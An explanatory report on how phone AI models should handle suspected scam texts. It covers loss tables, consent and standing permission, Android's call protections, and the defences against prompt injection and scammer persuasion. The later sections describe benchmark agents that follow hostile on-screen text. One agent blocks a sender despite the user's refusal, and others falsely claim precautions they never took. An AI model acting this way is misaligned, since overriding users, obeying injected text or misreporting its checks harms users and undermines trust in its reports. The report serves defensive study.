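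A refusal is weak evidence that the message is a scam. Suppose the chance that Bob's text is a scam was 10% before the question, and that people decline to save 90% of scammers' numbers and 60% of genuine ones, often because they can't be bothered. The refusal then raises the chance of a scam to about 14%. Under the earlier loss table, that would justify at most another question, such as "Do you know this person?" Blocking becomes the better choice only at 63%.

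### What the user may know

The best reason to ask about Bob is that the user may know him. They may remember him complaining about his phone company, and a well-timed question can prompt them to ring his old number, a check the assistant can't easily replace. People already check suspicious messages this way. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* quotes a participant in Hong Kong who rang their daughter, and the daughter asked whether someone had changed the phone number. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom already contacted trusted relatives directly when a source seemed suspicious.

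This argument is much weaker for the text supposedly from a bank. The user may know whether they have an account there or have just ordered a new card, but only the bank knows whether it sent the text.

Asking also leaves the user in control of who can reach them, and it makes responsibility clearer. A user who approves a block knows that it happened and can reverse it. But this works only if they read the question. Someone who is asked every other day may start tapping "yes" automatically, much as people learn to ignore alarms. The developer has then shifted the blame to a user who never really decided. If users don't read the questions, a record of each block, with the evidence for it and an undo button, might do more for accountability.

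### When the scammer has got there first

Some victims can't give a useful answer because the scammer has already shaped it. Google (2024) describes fraudsters who use the fear of losing money, or the hope of getting rich quickly, to persuade people to disable safeguards and ignore warnings. A user persuaded this way may say "No, it's my bank" as confidently as a user who isn't being scammed says "No, it's Bob."

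A user's refusal to block a sender is evidence that the message is genuine, but the evidence is weaker when the scam is persuasive. In the example of the text from the supposed bank, the chance of a scam was 75% after the assistant found that the bank had never used the sender's number. Suppose the assistant then proposes a block and the user refuses. If users refuse to block 95% of genuine senders and 30% of scammers, the chance of a scam falls to about 49%, and blocking is no longer the better choice under the loss table. But if the scam is so persuasive that users refuse to block 60% of the scammers, the chance falls only to about 65%, just above the threshold for blocking.

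An assistant that treated a refusal purely as evidence would therefore override the user in the second case. It could instead treat the refusal as a limit on what it may do, as Tang and colleagues treat permission. At 65%, the table gives an expected loss of about 20 units for a warning and 10 for a block, so respecting the refusal raises the expected loss by about 10 units. The table leaves out the effect of users discovering that the assistant has overruled them and switching it off, which would also remove its protection against every later scam.

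A temporary hold gets some of the benefit of acting but leaves the decision to the user. Android uses one when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen on a call with a number outside their contacts. It warns them, offers to end the call and screen sharing with one tap, and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says the pause helps break the "spell" of the scammer's story, and that the UK pilot helped thousands of users end potentially expensive calls. That count leaves out people who waited and then paid. A scammer who stays on the line can also keep persuading the victim during the pause.

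For the scam text, an assistant could disable the link for an hour and leave the message readable. The scammer made up the one-hour deadline, so a hold that outlasts it removes much of the pressure. If the text was genuine, the user could still reach the bank through its app. But after the user has explicitly said no, even a hold slightly overrides their decision, so the assistant should use one only if they agreed to it beforehand.

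### Permission given in advance

Standing permission, given in advance, addresses many of the reasons for asking every time. The user decides once, when nobody is pressuring them, and the assistant acts on that decision later. This also protects victims who have no time to answer or would give the wrong answer.

The permission has to specify both the action and the evidence. "Block texts that claim to be from my bank but come from a number it has never used, and tell me the same day" covers the scam text without affecting Bob. With only "Protect me from scams", the agent could repeat the original mistake of deciding that Bob was a scammer.

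If the user has given standing permission to block senders but then refuses a particular block, the refusal should normally override the permission, because it is newer and concerns this sender. A user who knows they get flustered might want the opposite, and could tell the assistant in advance to make them wait a day before it unblocks anyone who claims to be a bank. The user would then be choosing the restriction rather than having a developer impose it, though this distinction can be less clear when a worried relative sets up the phone.

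On some phones, the relative or another caregiver openly makes the decision. One is the RAZ Memory Cell Phone, which Verizon offers for people with memory problems. Its home screen shows the names and photos of up to six trusted contacts. The caregiver manages the contact list through a remote app and can block all calls from anyone not on it. This would keep out most scam callers, but it would also block Bob's new number until the caregiver added it.

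### Where phone makers draw the line

For suspicious messages, the products described earlier mostly leave blocking to the user. Meta says WhatsApp's Scam Alert gives people additional information and that they can turn it off at any time. Android goes further in a few situations.

| Situation | What Android does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text looks like a scam | Warns | Continue, or report and block |
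| The user dials a code that forwards their calls | Warns before the code takes effect | Decide whether to go ahead |
| The user opens a financial app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller | Warns and imposes a 30-second pause | Continue after the pause |
| An app tries to forward calls in the background | Blocks the attempt | Set up forwarding themselves |
| A call shows the bank's number, but the bank says it isn't calling | Ends the call and notifies the user | Ring the bank back |

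Pogorelec reports that the two call-forwarding protections were due in early December on Pixel and some other phones. In both cases, a scammer could receive the victim's one-time passwords. Android stops an app that tries to forward calls behind the user's back, but if a scammer has persuaded the user to enter the call-forwarding code, it gives a warning and leaves the choice to the user, even though this user may be in more danger.

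The automatic ending of bank calls goes furthest. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced it in May as "verified financial calls", initially for customers of Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, and Google promoted it again in October alongside its new message alerts. Google's *AbstractBankCallVerificationService*, a reference page for the banks' programmers, shows how the check works:

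1. A call arrives that appears to come from a number the bank has registered.
2. Android passes the number to the bank's app, together with the last digits of the user's own phone numbers where it can determine them.
3. The app checks whether the call is legitimate, if necessary by contacting the bank's servers, and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is that the bank isn't calling, Android hangs up and notifies the user.

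Some numbers don't need this check because the bank uses them only to receive calls. Android ends any call that appears to come from one of them.

This feature compares the number on the screen with the bank's own knowledge of whom it is calling, so it doesn't rely on the caller's words to detect a lie. That comparison is much better evidence than a scam score. However, it only covers numbers the bank has registered, so a scammer who claims to be the bank but calls from another number doesn't trigger the check.

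Google's descriptions differ on when Android ends a call, which matters for false alarms. According to the May announcement, Android ends the call if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, a help page, says that Android ends it if the bank "can't confirm" that the call is genuine. If the bank's servers are down, Android would let a genuine call continue under the first rule but end it under the second. The reference page mentions timeouts but doesn't make clear which rule applies to them.

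The user has little say during the call. The help page describes no way to keep the call going or turn the feature off, although users can turn off Android's separate caller ID and spam protection, as Google's *Use caller ID & spam protection* explains. The feature works only if the user has installed the bank's app and signed in, so removing the app would presumably disable it. After a call ends, the user can phone the bank on the official number on its website or their payment card.

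The missing override matters less here than it would for a blocked sender, because the user loses one conversation and can quickly start another. If wrongly ending a genuine call counts as a loss of 5 units, instead of the 20 in the loss table for a wrongly blocked text, acting is the best option once the chance of a scam passes about 17%. A clear denial from the bank should put the chance far above that.

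In an earlier arrangement, which Google described in 2024, customers of the British bank Monzo could open its app during a call to check whether they were really talking to Monzo. This gave them complete control but helped only those suspicious enough to look, while the newer feature protects people who aren't. An assistant could block the text from the supposed bank on similarly strong evidence if banks also confirmed which texts they had sent.

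### What one overstep does to trust

The case for respecting a refusal depends partly on how people react when an assistant goes against their wishes. Oh and colleagues studied this with 30 people, mostly students and all familiar with language models. Among other tasks, participants read four logs of a simulated week with an assistant, covering study sessions, groceries, deliveries and a workshop. They imagined being the user and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

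In one log, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session or a reminder. On day 2 the assistant asks, and the user agrees. On day 3 the user repeats the instruction. On day 4 the assistant adds a session and a reminder without asking, then tells the user. The times are right and nothing clashes.

When the assistant departed from the user's wishes after having followed them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points, even though the task result was correct. When it followed them again, trust rose by only 1.27 points. In weeks where it behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the final action as highly appropriate, at 4.71, so they recognised the good behaviour but did not fully forgive the lapse. One wrote that an agent "has to consistently behave well for a long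 time to recover trust".

The 1.86 points cover both overstepping and cases in which the assistant did too little, by asking again about something the user had already delegated. In a separate comparison, participants chose between an assistant that respected the user's wishes but left out some details and one that got every detail right but ignored those wishes. Their choices suggest that people mind overstepping more than doing too little.

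| What the user wanted | Assistant that respected this but left out details | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before any action | Asked first | 68.3% |
| Action without further approval | Acted at once | 15.0% |

Most participants would give up some quality to stop an assistant from acting without permission, but few would do so to avoid a needless question. This gives developers who are unsure what a user wants a reason to have the assistant ask.

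The study applies better to Bob's case than to scams in general. The assistant in the language-class log broke an explicit instruction that the user had given twice, much as the KnowU-Bench agent overrode an explicit refusal. Blocking a scammer when the user has never expressed a view might damage trust far less. None of the logs involved a scam or an overstep that protected the user from harm, and people may be more forgiving of an assistant that has just saved their money.

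Participants also read about the assistant instead of using it, and they were reminded of their earlier rating before giving a new one. The reminder may have encouraged them to record a change. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact figures can't be assumed to apply to people using an assistant on their phones.

### Help for older people

Both sides of the argument cite older people, who may find it harder to recognise an attack but may also object strongly to a device that manages their lives. Many rely on their families, but *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) cites research in which older people were reluctant to accept help or deliberately withheld information, and relatives stepped in late. An assistant could respond on time, but it would still face the same reluctance.

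Mendel, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Social Support Systems to Help Older Adults*, interviewed 18 older adults and used a prototype app that makes it easier to ask a relative for help. When the app recognises a possible safety problem, the user takes a screenshot, sends it to a helper chosen from their contacts and waits for an answer. An assistant that notices a suspicious text could similarly suggest a second opinion from someone the scammer hasn't been talking to. This is a useful option between asking the user and overruling them, and the user still chooses whom to involve and what to show them. The main drawback is that people may come to rely on others for decisions they could learn to make themselves, though a phone that silently blocked every scam might encourage the same habit.

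Timing such offers is difficult. In *Toward Proactive Support for Older Adults*, Mendel, Schuster and colleagues (2022) tried to predict when someone would welcome help with a phone safety problem. They presented nine written scenarios to 300 people in one study and 150 in another, and trained statistical models on the answers. They define proactive support by the user's willingness to receive it, which builds consent into the system from the start.

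But they also note that older adults are less able to detect attacks, so a model that predicts willingness could fail to intervene when the danger is greatest, just as one trained on acceptance could. *Toward Proactive Support for Older Adults* reports that the mix of ages in the sample also affected how well the models performed, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained mostly on younger people will suit older ones.

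Older people also disagree about how much they want a device to do. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), older adults compared three levels of automation for managing their medicines. They liked the fully automatic version least overall, but several of the 11 people interviewed preferred it because it left them less to remember and do by hand. One preferred manual control because a connected device that recorded their data made them anxious. Those who liked the middle option said its undo function helped balance support and control. Undo should be easier to use for a medication record than for a blocked text, though, because people know when they take their pills but don't know which messages they would have received.

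Surveys show broad support for intervention in principle. AARP, the American organisation for older people, found that 97% of US adults aged 50 and over think it important to make banks and payment apps halt suspicious payments and alert customers to possible fraud. For making phone companies use better technology against scam calls and texts, the figure was 98%. But these answers don't show how many messages from people like Bob respondents would give up to stop scams. A developer would learn more by asking each user which actions they want to delegate, and asking again after the first mistake.

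### What developers tell their models

An assistant's behaviour also depends on the general rules its model learned. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this. It should hold actions nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones. It should also be especially cautious before destructive steps, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

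The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take a similar position. A model should follow the user's explicit directions within OpenAI's own rules, but it may politely raise a concern if it has strong evidence that a direction isn't in the user's interest. It should also limit the side effects of its actions, especially those that are costly or hard to reverse.

Under either document, an assistant with access to the user's messages would have good reason to warn them, unprompted, about the text from the supposed bank. Blocking the sender needs more justification, and reporting them needs even more because it is harder to undo. A specific standing permission would supply much of that justification under both documents. If the user said no to a particular block, the assistant could explain once why it was worried, but it should leave the sender unblocked.

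## Can a suspicious message deceive the assistant that reads it?

A suspicious message can deceive the assistant that reads it. Anyone who knows a person's number can send them a text, and an assistant that checks every notification will read it even if the person never does. A scammer can aim a message at the person, the assistant, or both. Sometimes the scammer lies to the assistant as they would to a person. In a prompt injection, they write the message so that an AI system reading it treats part of it as an instruction.

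### Why a model can mistake a message for an instruction

A language model has to receive the text from the supposed bank in the same prompt as its developer's instructions in order to judge it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone enters a database command where a website expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection in the same way.

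Developers can make a suspicious message less likely to deceive the assistant by training models to prioritise trusted instructions, or by marking which text comes from outside. David C is more sceptical of filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can always reword the phrases.

Phone agents are particularly exposed to hostile text. *Not an A11y* (2026) points out that they reread the screen at every step, so such text can reach them in the middle of a task as well as at the start.

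Criminals have already tried to deceive AI assistants by email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found a campaign that combined a conventional lure for the recipient with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The sample message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass checks on the sender's reputation. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

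Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes how an assistant's summary could deceive a careful person. The person ignores a suspicious email, then asks their assistant to summarise the inbox, and the summary lists the same email as urgent. The summary is in the assistant's wording and leaves out the odd details that made them suspicious of the original.

### Three kinds of harm

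The simplest harm is that the assistant judges a scam to be safe and gives no warning, which can happen without an attack on its instructions. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), Microsoft's security team was looking for prompt injections but instead found ordinary phishing emails that used the same kind of disguise to get past spam filters. The team's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day.

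A detector's accuracy on ordinary scams can therefore overstate how well it will do once scammers adapt. The detector in the earlier example caught 95% of 50 scams, missing two or three. If a fifth of those scams contained text designed to mislead it, and that text worked half the time, the detector would miss about seven.

The second harm is a false block that someone provokes on purpose. Someone with a grudge against Bob, for example, might try to make the assistant treat him as a scammer. The false-positive rates discussed earlier describe accidents, so even a rate of 0.1% doesn't show how often the assistant would block a clinic that somebody had deliberately targeted. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It tested desktop agents running on ten models that are now old. In 50 of the tasks, text on the screen was meant to steer the agent into something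 risky, and on average the agents went along with it 89% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that unverified warnings and notifications easily influence the agents. None of those tasks measured whether an agent would block an innocent contact.

The most serious harm occurs when the assistant does what the scammer wants. In a run from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an agent read an email asking it to update an employee's bank account. It searched the staff spreadsheet and found that the person wasn't listed. It then added a new row with the name and account number from the email, rather than treating the missing entry as a warning sign.

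*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on emulated Android phones, also with older models. In 75 of the 110 cases, a deceptive pop-up or text message interrupted the agent's work. Excluding runs that failed for ordinary reasons, attacks at least partly succeeded against GPT-5 in 16% of cases and against the other models in 40–56%. Making one agent review its own steps reduced successful attacks from 35 to 27, but ordinary failures rose from 26 to 32.

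### Recognising a scam doesn't ensure safe behaviour

A model can identify a scam when someone asks about it and still fall for one while doing something else. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, presents SCAM, a test of 30 workplace scenarios. 1Password sells a password manager, so it has a commercial interest in how agents handle passwords. The agent has simulated email, a web browser, a password vault and forms to fill in. The user makes an ordinary request, such as opening a shared document, and the agent has to notice the danger by itself. Only a few scenarios involve prompt injection. In most, the agent encounters the danger by doing what the user asked.

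Eight models went through every scenario three times. Their average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even Opus opened a link to a fake login page, fetched the user's real password and submitted it. Opus was able to examine the address but did so only after submitting the password, when it correctly explained that the address was a lookalike and the page could be a phishing attempt.

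Meller contrasts these failures with a 2024 study in which GPT-4 detected over 99% of phishing websites. But SCAM tested other models on other material, so the two results don't show that the same model can detect phishing and still fail in this way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the direct comparison in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, each with a sign of the fraud visible before the final step, such as a payment. The same six models either carried out a user's request on each site or said whether it was a scam. The table shows four of the models.

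| Model | Recognised the scam when asked | Fell for it during a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 35% |

Haiku was the worst of the six models at recognising scams but fell for only about half as many as DeepSeek did. Some agents noted the suspicious terms and went ahead anyway, apparently treating the user's original request as permission to accept whatever the site required. All the models made payments more readily than they handed over passwords or wallet details.

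In RiOSWorld's 32 phishing-email tasks, agents showed an intention to take the risky step 95.8% of the time but completed it only 41.0% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely recognised well-disguised phishing emails, so much of the difference probably came from lack of skill. A more skilful agent with the same judgement would do more damage. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary emails, because the researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the risk.

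Written guidance can help a great deal. When 1Password gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice, such as to check an address before opening it, every model scored at least 94%. Critical failures, such as leaking a password, fell from 287 to 10 across all runs. But 1Password wrote both the advice and the test, and Meller doesn't report how often the advice made models refuse safe requests. In ScamWorld, a one-sentence warning made agents fall for fewer scams but also complete fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

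These agents were all doing tasks their users had requested. An assistant that only watches for scams has less reason to open a login page, but one that also shops and answers messages for its user has the same reason as these agents to continue, because it has a task to finish.

### Influence that reaches the user

Even if the assistant can only make suggestions, an outsider may be able to influence what it suggests. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with companies that wanted an assistant to recommend their product. The assistant chose among three options for its user. A company could write only the text attached to its own product, and it put instructions to the assistant in that text. It couldn't see the user's data, change the facts about any product or gain new permissions.

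With GPT-5 as the assistant, the simulated users' approval of the company's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in PARE, the simulated phone environment behind PARE-Bench. It rose from 15.9% to 62.8% and from 27.0% to 60.6% in two other environments. Each figure is an average over six models that played the user.

The assistant persuaded mostly by using what it knew about its user. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, instructions to promote the product raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%. When the instructions also led the assistant to explain how the product suited this user's needs, approval reached 79.9%. When the assistant offered help with the next steps but didn't give that explanation, approval reached only 34.0%. This is worrying for fraud because an assistant may know where its user banks, which a scammer texting thousands of people doesn't.

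The study is limited as evidence about scams because every product met the user's basic requirements, and the simulated user rejected every proposal that was replayed with a mismatched configuration. Real people might be harder or easier to persuade. Still, a read-only assistant that proposes actions and waits for approval clearly isn't immune, since its proposals can carry the outsider's influence.

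### A reader that can't act

The most promising defence is to separate the model that reads strangers' messages from the software that acts on them. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to block the user's contacts or open the user's bank app, so a model that has just read a stranger's text shouldn't be able to either. The KnowU-Bench agent, which read a suspicious thread and then blocked the sender, breaks this rule.

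A safer assistant could have one model read the message and return only the probability that it is a scam and a label from a fixed list, such as "claims to be a bank". Ordinary software would then use the loss table to choose whether to warn, ask or block. A hostile message could still distort the probability, so the assistant might judge a scam safe, but the message couldn't make the assistant send money or reveal a password. If the model instead passed on a summary in its own words, the summary could include the scammer's instructions.

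The software could also treat a message as evidence only against the number that sent it. Someone who wrote to the assistant about Bob could then get themselves blocked, but not Bob. This fails when a scammer fakes the sender's number, because blocking the number shown on a fake clinic text would block the real clinic. For numbers that matter to the user, the assistant should therefore warn about the message without blocking the number.

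Splitting the work adds little delay, but it can cause more threats to be missed. A fixed list of labels has no place for a scam its designers didn't foresee. A reader without tools also can't look up which numbers the bank has used before, but the software can check this for every text that claims to be from a bank, before the reader sees it.

### Few permissions, and confirmation for the rest

Developers can't stop every injection, so they also need to limit the damage. David C advises them to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call. An attacker could use a tool that only shows warnings to annoy or mislead the user, a blocking tool to cut off contacts, and a payment tool to empty the account. A single blocking function is easier to restrict than a GUI agent's control of the whole screen.

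Removing an assistant's permissions doesn't slow down its remaining actions, but it leaves the assistant unable to respond to some threats, such as a thief who already has the user's password and logs in to the bank at night.

Requiring confirmation lets the assistant keep such powers but adds a delay. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to a supplier's details. Both suit confirmation because they are costly and hard to reverse. Asking before every block is harder to justify, since the loss table shows that blocking at once is better when a scam is nearly certain.

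Wang and colleagues' result suggests that asking the user to approve an action is a weak safeguard if the user sees only an argument written by the assistant. For a payment, the software should fill in the approval request with facts it has checked itself, such as the amount, the account that will receive the money and whether the user has paid it before. This gives the scammer less influence over what the user reads, though a user who already believes the scammer may still approve the payment.

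### Checking the sender independently

A scam text can tell a convincing story, but it can't easily change the bank's own records. Models seldom check such sources, though. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a scammer who contacted agents through ordinary messages and tried to obtain money or sensitive information. The agents could use simulated apps and contacts to test the scammer's claims. The table covers the 160 tasks in Chinese, and its last column shows the results when the scammer also used prompt injection.

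| Agent's model | Claims it checked | Scam succeeded | Scam succeeded, with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 13.8% | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 15.8% | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.9% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 31.6% | 75.0% | 82.5% |

Without added instructions, DeepSeek checked more claims than any other model, but the scammer still usually succeeded against it. This was partly because the agent had no way to check in a quarter of the tasks, and in another quarter accomplices answered its enquiries and confirmed the scammer's story. A check therefore has to use a route that the scammer doesn't control, such as the bank's app or the number on the user's payment card, rather than a phone number in the suspicious text.

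Safety instructions almost eliminated GPT-5.4's losses to plain persuasion but left it vulnerable to prompt injection. Opus did better when the scammer also injected instructions, perhaps because those instructions exposed the scam. He et al. infer that resisting persuasion and resisting injection are separate abilities, so developers have to test both.

Some agents also falsely claimed to have taken precautions. One wrote "I have already called the police" without using any tool. Safety instructions increased the number of such claims by another model, GLM-5, from 187 to 221. Software should therefore run the check and record the result, so that the assistant's decision doesn't depend on the model's own report of the check.

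The assistant can check the phone's own records almost instantly, but the bank may take longer to reply than a scam with a one-hour deadline allows. If the user has agreed to such holds, the assistant can disable the link while it waits. It also needs a rule for when no answer comes, for instance because the bank's servers are down. If outages are unrelated to whether a text is genuine, a missing answer shouldn't change the assistant's estimate of how likely the text is to be a scam, so it should still ask the user about it.
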